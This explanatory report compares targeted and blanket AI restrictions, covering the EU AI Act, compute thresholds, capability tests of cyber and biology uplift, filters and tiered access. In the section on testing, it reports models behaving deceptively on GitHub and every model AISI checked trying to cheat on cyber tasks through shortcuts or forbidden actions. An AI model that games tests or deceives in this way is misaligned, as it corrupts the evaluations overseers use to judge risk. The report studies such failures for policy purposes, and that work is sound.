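# Targeted and Blanket Restrictions on AI Capabilities and Compute, and How Their Enforcement Is Kept Accountable

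## What makes a restriction targeted or blanket

A targeted restriction on AI covers only a specific capability, use, resource or actor for which there is evidence of danger, while a blanket restriction covers a whole category, whether or not anyone has shown each member to be dangerous. A law can forbid one use, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, control an input, such as the advanced chips that developers need, or restrict every AI system above a certain size. Supporters of narrow rules object that broad ones stop a great deal of harmless work. Supporters of broad rules reply that nobody can yet identify the dangers well enough to target them individually. Both kinds of rule need someone to enforce them, and the enforcer's powers also need limits.

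### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it data and having computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the output improves. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. No authority can reliably recall the downloaded copies.

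Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. Regulators like compute because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, whereas people can easily copy data, algorithms and weights. But compute is an imperfect basis for regulation. The paper also notes that some specialized systems do impressive things with little compute, and that small systems for military use could pose major risks.

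A rule can apply to training but not inference, or the reverse. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of inference-time governance, found that every existing compute-threshold regime it compared imposes duties on training but not on inference.

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat them as the top tier of "foundation models", which take large amounts of data and compute to produce and can power many applications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a more exact definition, under which a general-purpose model or system is frontier if its scores on broad tests of ability trail the best by a year or less. This kind of definition keeps up with the technology, whereas a FLOP threshold written into law stays the same until someone changes it.

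### Six parts of a restriction

Words like "broad" and "heavy" hide a good deal, and it helps to take a rule apart. Any restriction has six parts:

- What it restricts. This may be a use, an ability, an input such as chips, or the act of training or releasing a model.
- What triggers it, such as a test result, an amount of compute or an accident.
- How strong it is, from a duty to file a report, through a license, to a flat ban.
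- Whom it covers: developers, sellers, cloud companies, users, or only some of these.
- How long it lasts.
- Who decides, and on what evidence. The developer's own word is one kind of evidence, and an outside tester's findings are another.

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), a response from the Institute for Law & AI to a draft of the California report, gives much the same list but applies it to how a law might release a model from its duties. The options vary in the evidence, the decision maker, the duration, the speed, and whether the decision follows a formula or weighs several factors. A rule's exemptions therefore need the same scrutiny as its criteria for coverage, because a broad rule with an easy exemption can be narrower in practice than it looks on paper.

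The trigger for a restriction is usually a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger itself. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the trade-off between accuracy and convenience in proxies for AI risk. Regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor guide to risk. Data on how people use a released model may track risk well but be hard to collect.

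Much regulation outside AI also works through proxies, as Schauer and Zeckhauser observed in *Regulation by generalization* (2007). A driver over the blood-alcohol limit commits an offense even if not drunk. The old objection is that innocent people deserve a chance to show that the proxy is wrong in their case. New York once banned the sale of magazines without covers, because some retailers returned the covers for a refund and then sold the magazines they had promised to destroy. In 1961 the state's highest court struck the law down for presuming guilt. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the court was mistaken, because ordinary trials also convict on probabilities and a published rule at least tells people in advance what is illegal. The equivalent dispute for AI is whether a developer above a compute threshold may argue for an exemption.

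### Scope, strictness and timing

How much a rule covers is independent of how severe it is. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has both a narrow rule with heavy penalties and a broad rule that starts with a mild requirement. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page in an independent guide to the Act. The Act also sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute, which covers every general-purpose model above it, whether or not the model is dangerous. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must first notify the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, within two weeks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out.

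Both preventive and reactive restrictions can be targeted or blanket. A preventive rule, such as a license, applies before any harm occurs, and a reactive rule, such as a product recall, applies after something has gone wrong. A license for one type of chip is preventive and fairly narrow. When aviation regulators ground an entire type of aircraft after a crash, their rule is reactive but covers hundreds of sound aircraft.

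People don't always have to choose between targeted and blanket restrictions. In one report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend "targeted interventions" and also accept thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

### The definitions applied to five rules

The table breaks five rules into their parts. Two are provisions of the EU AI Act. The other three are general types: a license requirement for exporting AI chips, an emergency order that temporarily halts one model, and a ban on all training above a compute ceiling.

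| Rule | What it restricts | Trigger | Strength | Whom it covers | Duration | Who decides, on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Ten practices | Sale or use for a listed practice | Ban, some with exceptions | Sellers and users | Indefinite, with regular review | Legislators choose the practices; authorities judge each case |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP presumption | General-purpose models | Training compute | Notice and extra duties | Developers | Until the Commission changes the number | The compute count, unless the developer rebuts it |
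| Chip export license | Sales of AI chips abroad | Type of chip and destination | Permission first | Exporters, and through them buyers | As long as the rule stands | Licensing officials, on facts about the sale |
| Emergency order | One model | Evidence about that model | Halt | Its developer, perhaps its users | Temporary | An official, often on incomplete evidence |
| Ban above a ceiling | Large training runs | Planned compute | Ban | Every developer | Until someone moves the ceiling | Rule-makers, in advance |

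Article 5 is the clearest case of a targeted restriction in force. The original text, which the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same test of harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
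- predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality
- building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion
- live face recognition and similar remote identification by police in public places

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans in July 2026. One covers systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both apply from December 2, 2026, according to IRIS Merlin (2026), a legal news service of the European Audiovisual Observatory.

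The two additions show how finely drafters can aim. A company that sells an image generator breaks the new bans in only two situations. Either the company intends the system to produce the forbidden material, or such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A user breaks them only by using the system for that purpose. The explanatory paragraphs of the regulation leave developers free to build the underlying ability to generate images. So the target is a use and a failure to take precautions, and the capability itself stays legal. (*Chapter II* tells readers that no consent can make a listed practice lawful. For intimate images that is misleading, because the ban applies only where consent is missing.)

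Even so, some of Article 5's bans are broader than others. The ban on manipulation requires actual or likely significant harm. The ban on inferring emotions at work has no such requirement, so it acts as a blanket restriction within its scope, covering harmless tools as well as oppressive ones, with exceptions only for medical and safety purposes. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter on the article, accordingly separates its absolute prohibitions from its relative ones. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying the article requires a case-by-case assessment.

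The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that every rule is a generalization, since a rule covers a class of events and an instruction about a single event is a command. Pure case-by-case judgment and rigid rules are the ends of a continuum, and a rule's position on it depends on how large its category is and how strictly officials must follow the rule. On this account, "targeted" and "blanket" are directions on a scale. Calling Article 5 targeted is still useful, because legislators looked at each practice and gave reasons for banning it, but a rule can be narrow in one of its six parts and broad in another.

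Chip export licensing rules are hard to classify. They restrict one resource and usually name certain destinations, so they meet the definition of targeted. But to a university hospital in one of those countries, the restriction looks like a blanket one, because the hospital needs a license to buy chips just as a weapons laboratory does. Licensing makes the restriction narrower if officials actually examine each sale, but if they refuse nearly all of them, it is effectively a ban.

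The $10^{25}$ FLOP line has a blanket trigger, but its effect is much less blanket. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the legal criterion is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and compute above the line only creates a presumption that it does. A developer, unlike New York's magazine sellers, can contest the presumption. It can do so with evidence of what its model can and cannot do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

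The remaining two rules are near the ends of the scale. An emergency order concerns one model, so in Schauer's terms it is closer to a command than to a rule. A ban above a ceiling is both blanket and strict. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a compute threshold as the trigger for a pause in AI development, defends this breadth on the grounds that tests of a model cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose, so waiting for evidence about each model would let unknown dangers through. The strength of this argument depends in part on how often broad thresholds and narrow tests lead to errors, and on the consequences of each kind of error.

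### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Schauer adds that larger categories are more likely to have both problems. A blanket compute threshold for AI can stop many harmless projects and still miss a dangerous model just below it. Under-inclusion is easy to overlook here because critics of blanket AI rules mostly complain about over-inclusion.

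Narrow lists can also fail, because drafters leave things out. Until this year, Article 5 did not mention "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes. According to the Portuguese government's notice *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, the Commission's 2026 review of the list identified a potential gap there. By then the apps had spread widely. Compute thresholds also go wrong over time, as Weil and colleagues expect by default. Large models may turn out to be manageable and no longer merit attention, while better algorithms give models below the threshold dangerous abilities.

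Fixing the two errors also takes different amounts of authority. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest step, but extending the rule to bears and pigs looks more like making new law. By the same logic, an official can excuse a harmless model above a compute line with little controversy, but needs clearer permission to restrict a dangerous one below it. The AI Act explicitly grants that permission by letting the Commission designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute.

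As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 models a year exceed a compute threshold and 5 of them are dangerous, while 2 other dangerous models fall below it. A government could ban all 100, which would stop the 5 dangerous models but also block 95 harmless ones. Or it could test all 100 and ban only those that fail. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, this policy would on average stop 4 dangerous models, let 1 through, and block 9.5 harmless ones.

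Let $H$ be the cost of missing a dangerous model and $L$ the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one. The total costs are

$$\text{ban: } 95L + 2H \qquad\qquad \text{test: } 9.5L + 3H$$

The 2 dangerous models below the line appear on both sides and cancel out. The ban is better only when $H > 85.5L$, meaning that missing one dangerous model is worse than blocking about 85 harmless ones. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, it lets 3 of the 5 through, its total loss rises to $9.5L + 5H$, and the ban is better when $H > 28.5L$. With no test at all, the choice is between banning 100 models and banning none, and the ban is better when $H > 19L$.

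So the better a government's tests are, the weaker its case for a broad ban. Schauer and Zeckhauser state the general principle that the best rule weighs how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it does. People with the same facts can still disagree about how to weigh the errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this point about audit thresholds, where some people will accept needless scrutiny of safe companies and others will accept too little scrutiny of dangerous ones. In the example, they would be disagreeing about the ratio of $H$ to $L$, which no test of a model will settle.

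The example also assumes that the government tests only the models above the line. If it ran the same test on smaller models too, it would catch 1.6 of the 2 dangerous small models and miss 1.4 dangerous models in all, compared with 2 for the ban. It would also flag a tenth of the harmless small models. If there were fewer than 855 of those, testing everything would miss fewer dangerous models and block fewer harmless ones than the ban, not counting the cost of running the tests. With tens of thousands of small models, it would block far more harmless work than the ban does. Weil and colleagues recommend a middle course, using compute as a first filter and then testing capabilities.

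This arithmetic leaves out several considerations, and they don't all favor the same rule. Using a single value for $H$ assumes that every missed danger causes the same loss and that society recovers from it. If one missed model could do irreversible harm, an average over many years is misleading, because there may be no later years in which to correct the rule. That possibility favors the ban, as do errors that many tests share. Suppose a regulator adds a second test with the same success rates and blocks any model that fails either one. If the two tests err independently, together they miss only 0.2 of the 5 dangerous models, and the ban becomes worthwhile only if $H$ exceeds about $385L$. If they make exactly the same mistakes, because both look for the same warning signs, the second test adds nothing and the threshold stays at $85.5L$. A regulator who sees two clean results may not know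 which case applies.

On the other side, $L$ may be larger than it seems, because a blocked harmless model might have found a drug or repaired insecure software. If a ban applies above a certain amount of compute, some developers will also work hard to get dangerous abilities from less compute, and the 2 dangerous models below the line could become 4 or 5. Most importantly, the example assumes we know how many of the 100 models are dangerous, which real regulators don't.

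### Accountability in two directions

Enforcement is accountable when developers answer to an authority and the authority answers to courts, legislators and the public. Developers answer to the authority by reporting to it, opening their systems to inspection, and paying fines or withdrawing products when they break the rules. Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach to holding developers accountable as "trust but verify".

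The more a rule leaves to an authority's judgment, the more the authority's duties matter. Schauer contrasts a police officer who may fine anyone driving over 55 miles per hour with one whose orders are to "keep the peace". The first officer decides how fast a car was going but not what speed is unlawful. A compute threshold resembles the speed limit, while a power to stop "dangerous" models resembles the order to keep the peace. This is a drawback of targeting, because the more closely a decision fits the individual case, the more an official has to decide and the more room there is for error or favoritism. Blanket rules shift this discretion to whoever sets the threshold and grants exemptions. Weil and colleagues suggest that legislators write the purpose of a threshold into the statute, so that an agency cannot stretch a law about extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots. Sastry and colleagues,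 who count concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute, want procedural safeguards on every such control.

Article 5 contains a detailed model of how to supervise an authority. It bans live face recognition by police in public places, but lets member states permit it for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Before each use, the police must get approval from a court or an independent administrative body whose decision is binding. In an emergency they may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if refused they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They must also notify two regulators of each use. Those regulators report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes annual figures.

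The AI Office also works under limits. For certain AI systems, the 2026 regulation gives it the powers of a market surveillance authority, which can order a product off the market. Where the law sets conditions on one of its powers, the office may not avoid them by using a more general power. It must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Officials can also fail by not acting. About a year after the first Article 5 bans took effect in February 2025, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, and that responsibility was split among many national bodies. The lack of announcements may mean that companies dropped the banned practices, or that nobody was checking. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this problem for systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. When a national authority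 asks the office to act, the office should reply within four months, either stating that it intends to use its powers or explaining why it will not.

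## Restricting specific dangerous capabilities

A capability restriction applies only to models that can do a specific dangerous thing, such as break into a well-defended network without help. A compute threshold is meant to cover the same models, but it uses compute as a proxy for what they can do. If capability restrictions work, they leave far more of the harmless models unrestricted. But they require tests good enough to tell the dangerous models from the rest, and someone has to decide how much ability is too much.

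### From a threat to a decision

Restricting a dangerous capability begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how, and which part of the task they cannot do today. In biology, the usual worry is someone with no laboratory training who wants to make a virus. In hacking, it is an attacker who could hit many more targets if an AI model did the labor. The threat model needs to identify what attackers cannot yet do because an AI model that only repeats what any search engine offers adds little danger.

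Next, someone has to set a threshold. The large developers do this in their own safety frameworks. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, name Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, each of which sets capability levels that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on use. The "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's framework shows what such a definition looks like. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

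- It finds and builds working "zero-day" exploits, meaning attacks on flaws that defenders don't yet know about. It must do so at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It devises and carries out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

Words like "many" and "hardened" take a lot of judgment to apply. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the readiness of compute thresholds "high", with no technical hurdles left, and that of capability thresholds only "medium", with significant effort still needed.

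Testers then test the model with its safeguards switched off. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, does this to find a model's maximum ability and describes it as common practice. Safeguards can fail, and thieves can steal a model's weights, so a test with safeguards on could miss the danger. Testing without them is also risky. In one cyber test, where AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers (programs that screen requests to the model and its answers), the model behaved deceptively on GitHub, a real platform where programmers share code.

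A high score does not show how much the model helps a person. To measure that, researchers compare people who have the model with similar people who have only existing tools, and call the difference "uplift". Measuring uplift matters a great deal in biology, where someone still has to handle the cells, but less when the model can do the whole job alone, as in autonomous hacking.

The last step is to decide what to do, usually on incomplete evidence.

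### Who has to prove what

Let $p$ be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a model has the dangerous ability. As before, $H$ is the cost of missing a dangerous model and $L$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Restricting the model is the cheaper choice on average when

$$pH > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{H+L}.$$

If $H$ is 99 times $L$, the cut-off is 1%. If the two are equal, it is 50%.

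Laws rarely state a probability like this. They assign a burden of proof, which determines whether a developer may release a model that is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. Suppose $p$ is 20%. The developer may release the model if an authority must show that it is more likely dangerous than not, but not if the developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1%.

The main argument for making developers prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability is that they have the model, the usage records and the engineers, while an authority sees only what it can compel or persuade them to share. Another is that developers profit from the release. The argument against is that no finite set of tests can prove an ability absent, so a standard of proof too strict for anyone to meet turns a targeted restriction into a blanket ban. If the authority must prove danger instead, and its tests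 are weak, it can never do so and the restriction is never enforced.

OpenAI accepted something close to the stricter burden before it released GPT-6 Astra. It announced that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security because preliminary results were so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not wait for proof that the model had reached that threshold. But a company can change such a policy whenever it likes, and it judges its own evidence.

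### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's earlier exercise, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later AISI post reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

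The institute then built a harder one, called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives its aim as finding out whether a model can discover and exploit a way through a company network whose builders planted none. The construction took five months, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI ran three OpenAI models on it, all with their cyber safeguards disabled:

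| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Besides running known tools, the models formed hypotheses, tried experiments and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier exercises.

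Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate for this network. If the runs were independent, a true success rate below about 78% would produce that result less than 5% of the time, because $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, since AISI tested only one of this kind.

The test also differed from a real attack. No security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The error matters most for OpenAI's threshold, which refers to attacks carried out from start to finish, because a model with a head start has not quite shown it can do that. It matters less for the comparison between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the error cannot explain the gap. Repeating the test without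 the error would settle whether the head start affected the result, and anyone relying on that result to restrict a model should want the test repeated.

AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They bear mainly on the part of the definition about new attack strategies. For the part about zero-days in real systems, a better guide is FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware from the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

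| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly the stronger model, but it solved nothing in the top category. It also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the human difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. A developer could contest these figures if a rule required an authority to prove "many" hardened systems vulnerable, but the figures would give the developer little help if it had to prove the reverse.

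### A laboratory trial with novices

Hacking tests can run entirely on computers, but biology tests also need laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other group of 77 could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, without safety classifiers. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and were told only the goal of each task. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

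The tasks modeled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a laboratory virus with a fluorescent marker. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with access cutting novices' chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

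The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models may have helped somewhat. For cell growth, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

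Whether the trial's data justify a restriction depends on who bears the burden of proof and how large an effect counts. An authority that had to show danger would fail, because the main result shows no significant effect. A developer that had to show its models do not double a novice's success would also fail, because the trial cannot exclude a doubling. If the developer only had to rule out a tripling, the pooled estimate would be barely enough.

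These results do not describe the models of December 2026, because the trial ended in August 2025. Its newest models were GPT-5, which participants could use for about two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they had for a few days. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and let participants practice the steps separately, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could run the whole project.

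### Four ways to restrict a capability

The most common way to restrict a dangerous capability is a filter. A developer can train the model to decline certain requests, or run a separate classifier that reads the conversation and blocks it. Developers can tighten a filter the day they notice a new kind of misuse. A filter's main weakness is that it has access to the request but not the intention behind it, so it blocks some legitimate requests and allows some harmful ones, and people with bad intentions can disguise what they are asking.

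Tiered access restricts capabilities based on who the user is rather than what they request. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Anyone could use a deliberately limited model for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger models, with stricter checks for more capable ones. Only vetted organizations could use the most capable systems, subject to identity checks, full records of use and possible loss of access. A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these factors indicated different tiers, the highest would apply, so a developer could not lower a powerful model's tier by calling it educational.

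A developer can also leave hazardous material out of training, so that the model never learns it. Unlike a filter, this leaves no hidden knowledge for a user to unlock. But the developer has to choose what to remove before training, when it is hard to know what will matter, and correcting a mistake can mean training again. Even a vetted virologist can't get the missing knowledge from the model, yet any user who has the missing documents can give them to it. The method works better for facts that appear in a limited number of texts than for skills that a model builds up from all its training data.

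Some controls operate outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This works regardless of which model the customer used, if any. It also covers a step that the novice trial skipped, since Hong and colleagues gave participants ready-made DNA fragments that a real novice would have to buy. Screening still depends on nearly every seller taking part, because a buyer refused by one can try another, and comparison with known sequences is less reliable for new designs. Hacking has no equivalent checkpoint, since an attacker needs nothing physical except a computer. The closest substitute is to fix vulnerable software before attackers get to it.

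### One model, two sets of permissions

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos combine filters with tiered access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programs.

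Starting in June, when a user of the original Fable 5 made certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or "distillation" (using a model's answers to train another), the system passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This is milder than a refusal, because the user often still got an answer, from a model less able to do harm. But a security engineer whose legitimate question goes to the weaker model still loses the stronger model's capabilities.

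According to IntuitionLabs, Mythos 5.1 kept the safeguards that restrict dual-use biology research, which can serve both medicine and weapons, and Anthropic ran a separate invitation-only program for vetted life scientists. A company that needs help defending its network therefore does not automatically get help with biological viruses. This restriction is very narrow because it depends on both the topic and the user.

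Anthropic has published figures related to how often its filters stop harmless requests, but none gives that rate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledges that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and because misuse is presumably rare, most of them are probably mistaken. For example, if 5% of sessions trigger the filter and one session in a thousand is malicious, then at least 49 of the 50 sessions blocked in every thousand are harmless. Calculating a wrongful-refusal rate would require a sample of harmless requests and a count of how many the filter stopped. Measuring how many dangerous requests get through would require a separate test.

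*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the mix of requests stayed about the same, the company had been blocking roughly seven biology requests for every one it still blocked two months later. The first setting wasn't necessarily a mistake, since Anthropic had deliberately tuned it to be cautious at launch. But the change shows that a targeted filter can block far more than its target, and that a developer can correct this within two months, which is usually faster than a statute can be amended.

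Anthropic decides who qualifies for Mythos. It first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a program it ran with the US government. The government has gone further with OpenAI, which in June limited the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small vetted group at the government's request, according to *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026).

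Each gatekeeper has a drawback. A developer knows the model best and can act fast, but it is choosing among its own customers, and some applicants may be its competitors. An informal government request is also fast, but it leaves an excluded company with little to appeal against. Toh and Jain describe developers' own decisions as quick but unverified, and statutory thresholds as authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would publish the criteria for each tier and the evidence it requires. Published criteria would help university laboratories and small security firms that no company thinks to invite. But the body would need enough staff to review applications quickly, because applicants have no access while they wait and attackers may already be at work.

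### Whether tests find the danger in time

Capability targeting assumes that someone can measure a danger before it does harm. One reason to doubt this is that models sometimes cheat on tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that when AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on cyber tasks, all five tried to use shortcuts or forbidden actions instead of the intended solution. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, met the same problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the final measurement depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. In a hacking test, cheating is especially hard to distinguish from a legitimate solution, because exploiting a bug in the test is itself hacking.

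METR's work also shows the limits of outside testing done at a developer's invitation. METR was bound by a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Later sections cover stronger forms of outside review.

The other reason is that a careful trial takes months, and models improve in the meantime. AISI cites results in which performance on software tasks doubles every 4.2 months. More than fifteen months have passed since the novice trial ended, enough for over three doublings at that pace, though nobody has shown that laboratory help improves as fast as programming. Tests also become outdated, because a network that every new model defeats can no longer be used to compare them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the Zero Energy network to hold out for much longer.

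Defenders of targeting can answer that an early warning matters more for a restriction than an exact measurement. A success on a fair test proves that a model has an ability, even if the testers don't understand well how it works. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and OpenAI rated the model Critical at launch. The warning therefore came in time for OpenAI to act on it, although the public did not see AISI's results until about two weeks after the launch.

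This reply works much better for successes than for failures. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, the testers used it badly, or they chose the wrong task. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have known how to use the models well, and two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image. A rule that restricts a model after a positive test therefore has firmer support than one that clears a model after a negative test.

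### Whether dangerous skills come apart from useful ones

Targeting also assumes that a developer can restrict a dangerous ability without weakening useful ones, which looks doubtful for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI sees cyberattack skill increasingly as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, so developers don't need to train it explicitly. Engineers fixing a software flaw and attackers exploiting it must both find it first. If a developer removed everything a model knows about such flaws, it would remove much of what makes the model a good programmer.

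Few people ever need help with virology, which makes biology look easier to restrict. In the novice trial, however, models helped most clearly with growing cells, a routine task in cancer research and drug development. Nobody would think of restricting advice on that. If uplift comes mainly from ordinary skills like this, a filter for dangerous-sounding topics will miss most of it.

A developer can restrict a dangerous capability by limiting who can use it, without removing it from the model. Fable and Mythos have the same abilities, but Anthropic offers them to different groups of users. A legislator could likewise keep the capability legal and restrict unsupervised access to it, much as a pharmacy stocks drugs that it will not sell to everyone. A restriction also doesn't have to cover every step of a dangerous project. Making a virus requires all the steps, so blocking help with the step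 that requires the rarest skill may be enough, even if advice on growing cells remains unrestricted.

I find no fault in this logic, but...

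## Training-compute thresholds

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive, and most models don't need it. The main laws on frontier models therefore start with the amount of computation used to train a model, which is cheaper to determine. A training-compute threshold is the amount, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

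### Why regulators count compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the standard case for these thresholds. Training a leading model requires a great deal of compute. The amount is a number, so two people can calculate it separately and compare answers, which they can't do with a judgment about danger. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and others can check it afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold excludes universities and small companies. In December 2024, only a handful of companies were developing models in the EU's top category, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

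Developers can estimate training compute before training begins. This is the main advantage of compute thresholds over capability tests, which require an existing model. A regulator who learns of a planned training run can ask about safety while the developer can still change the plan.

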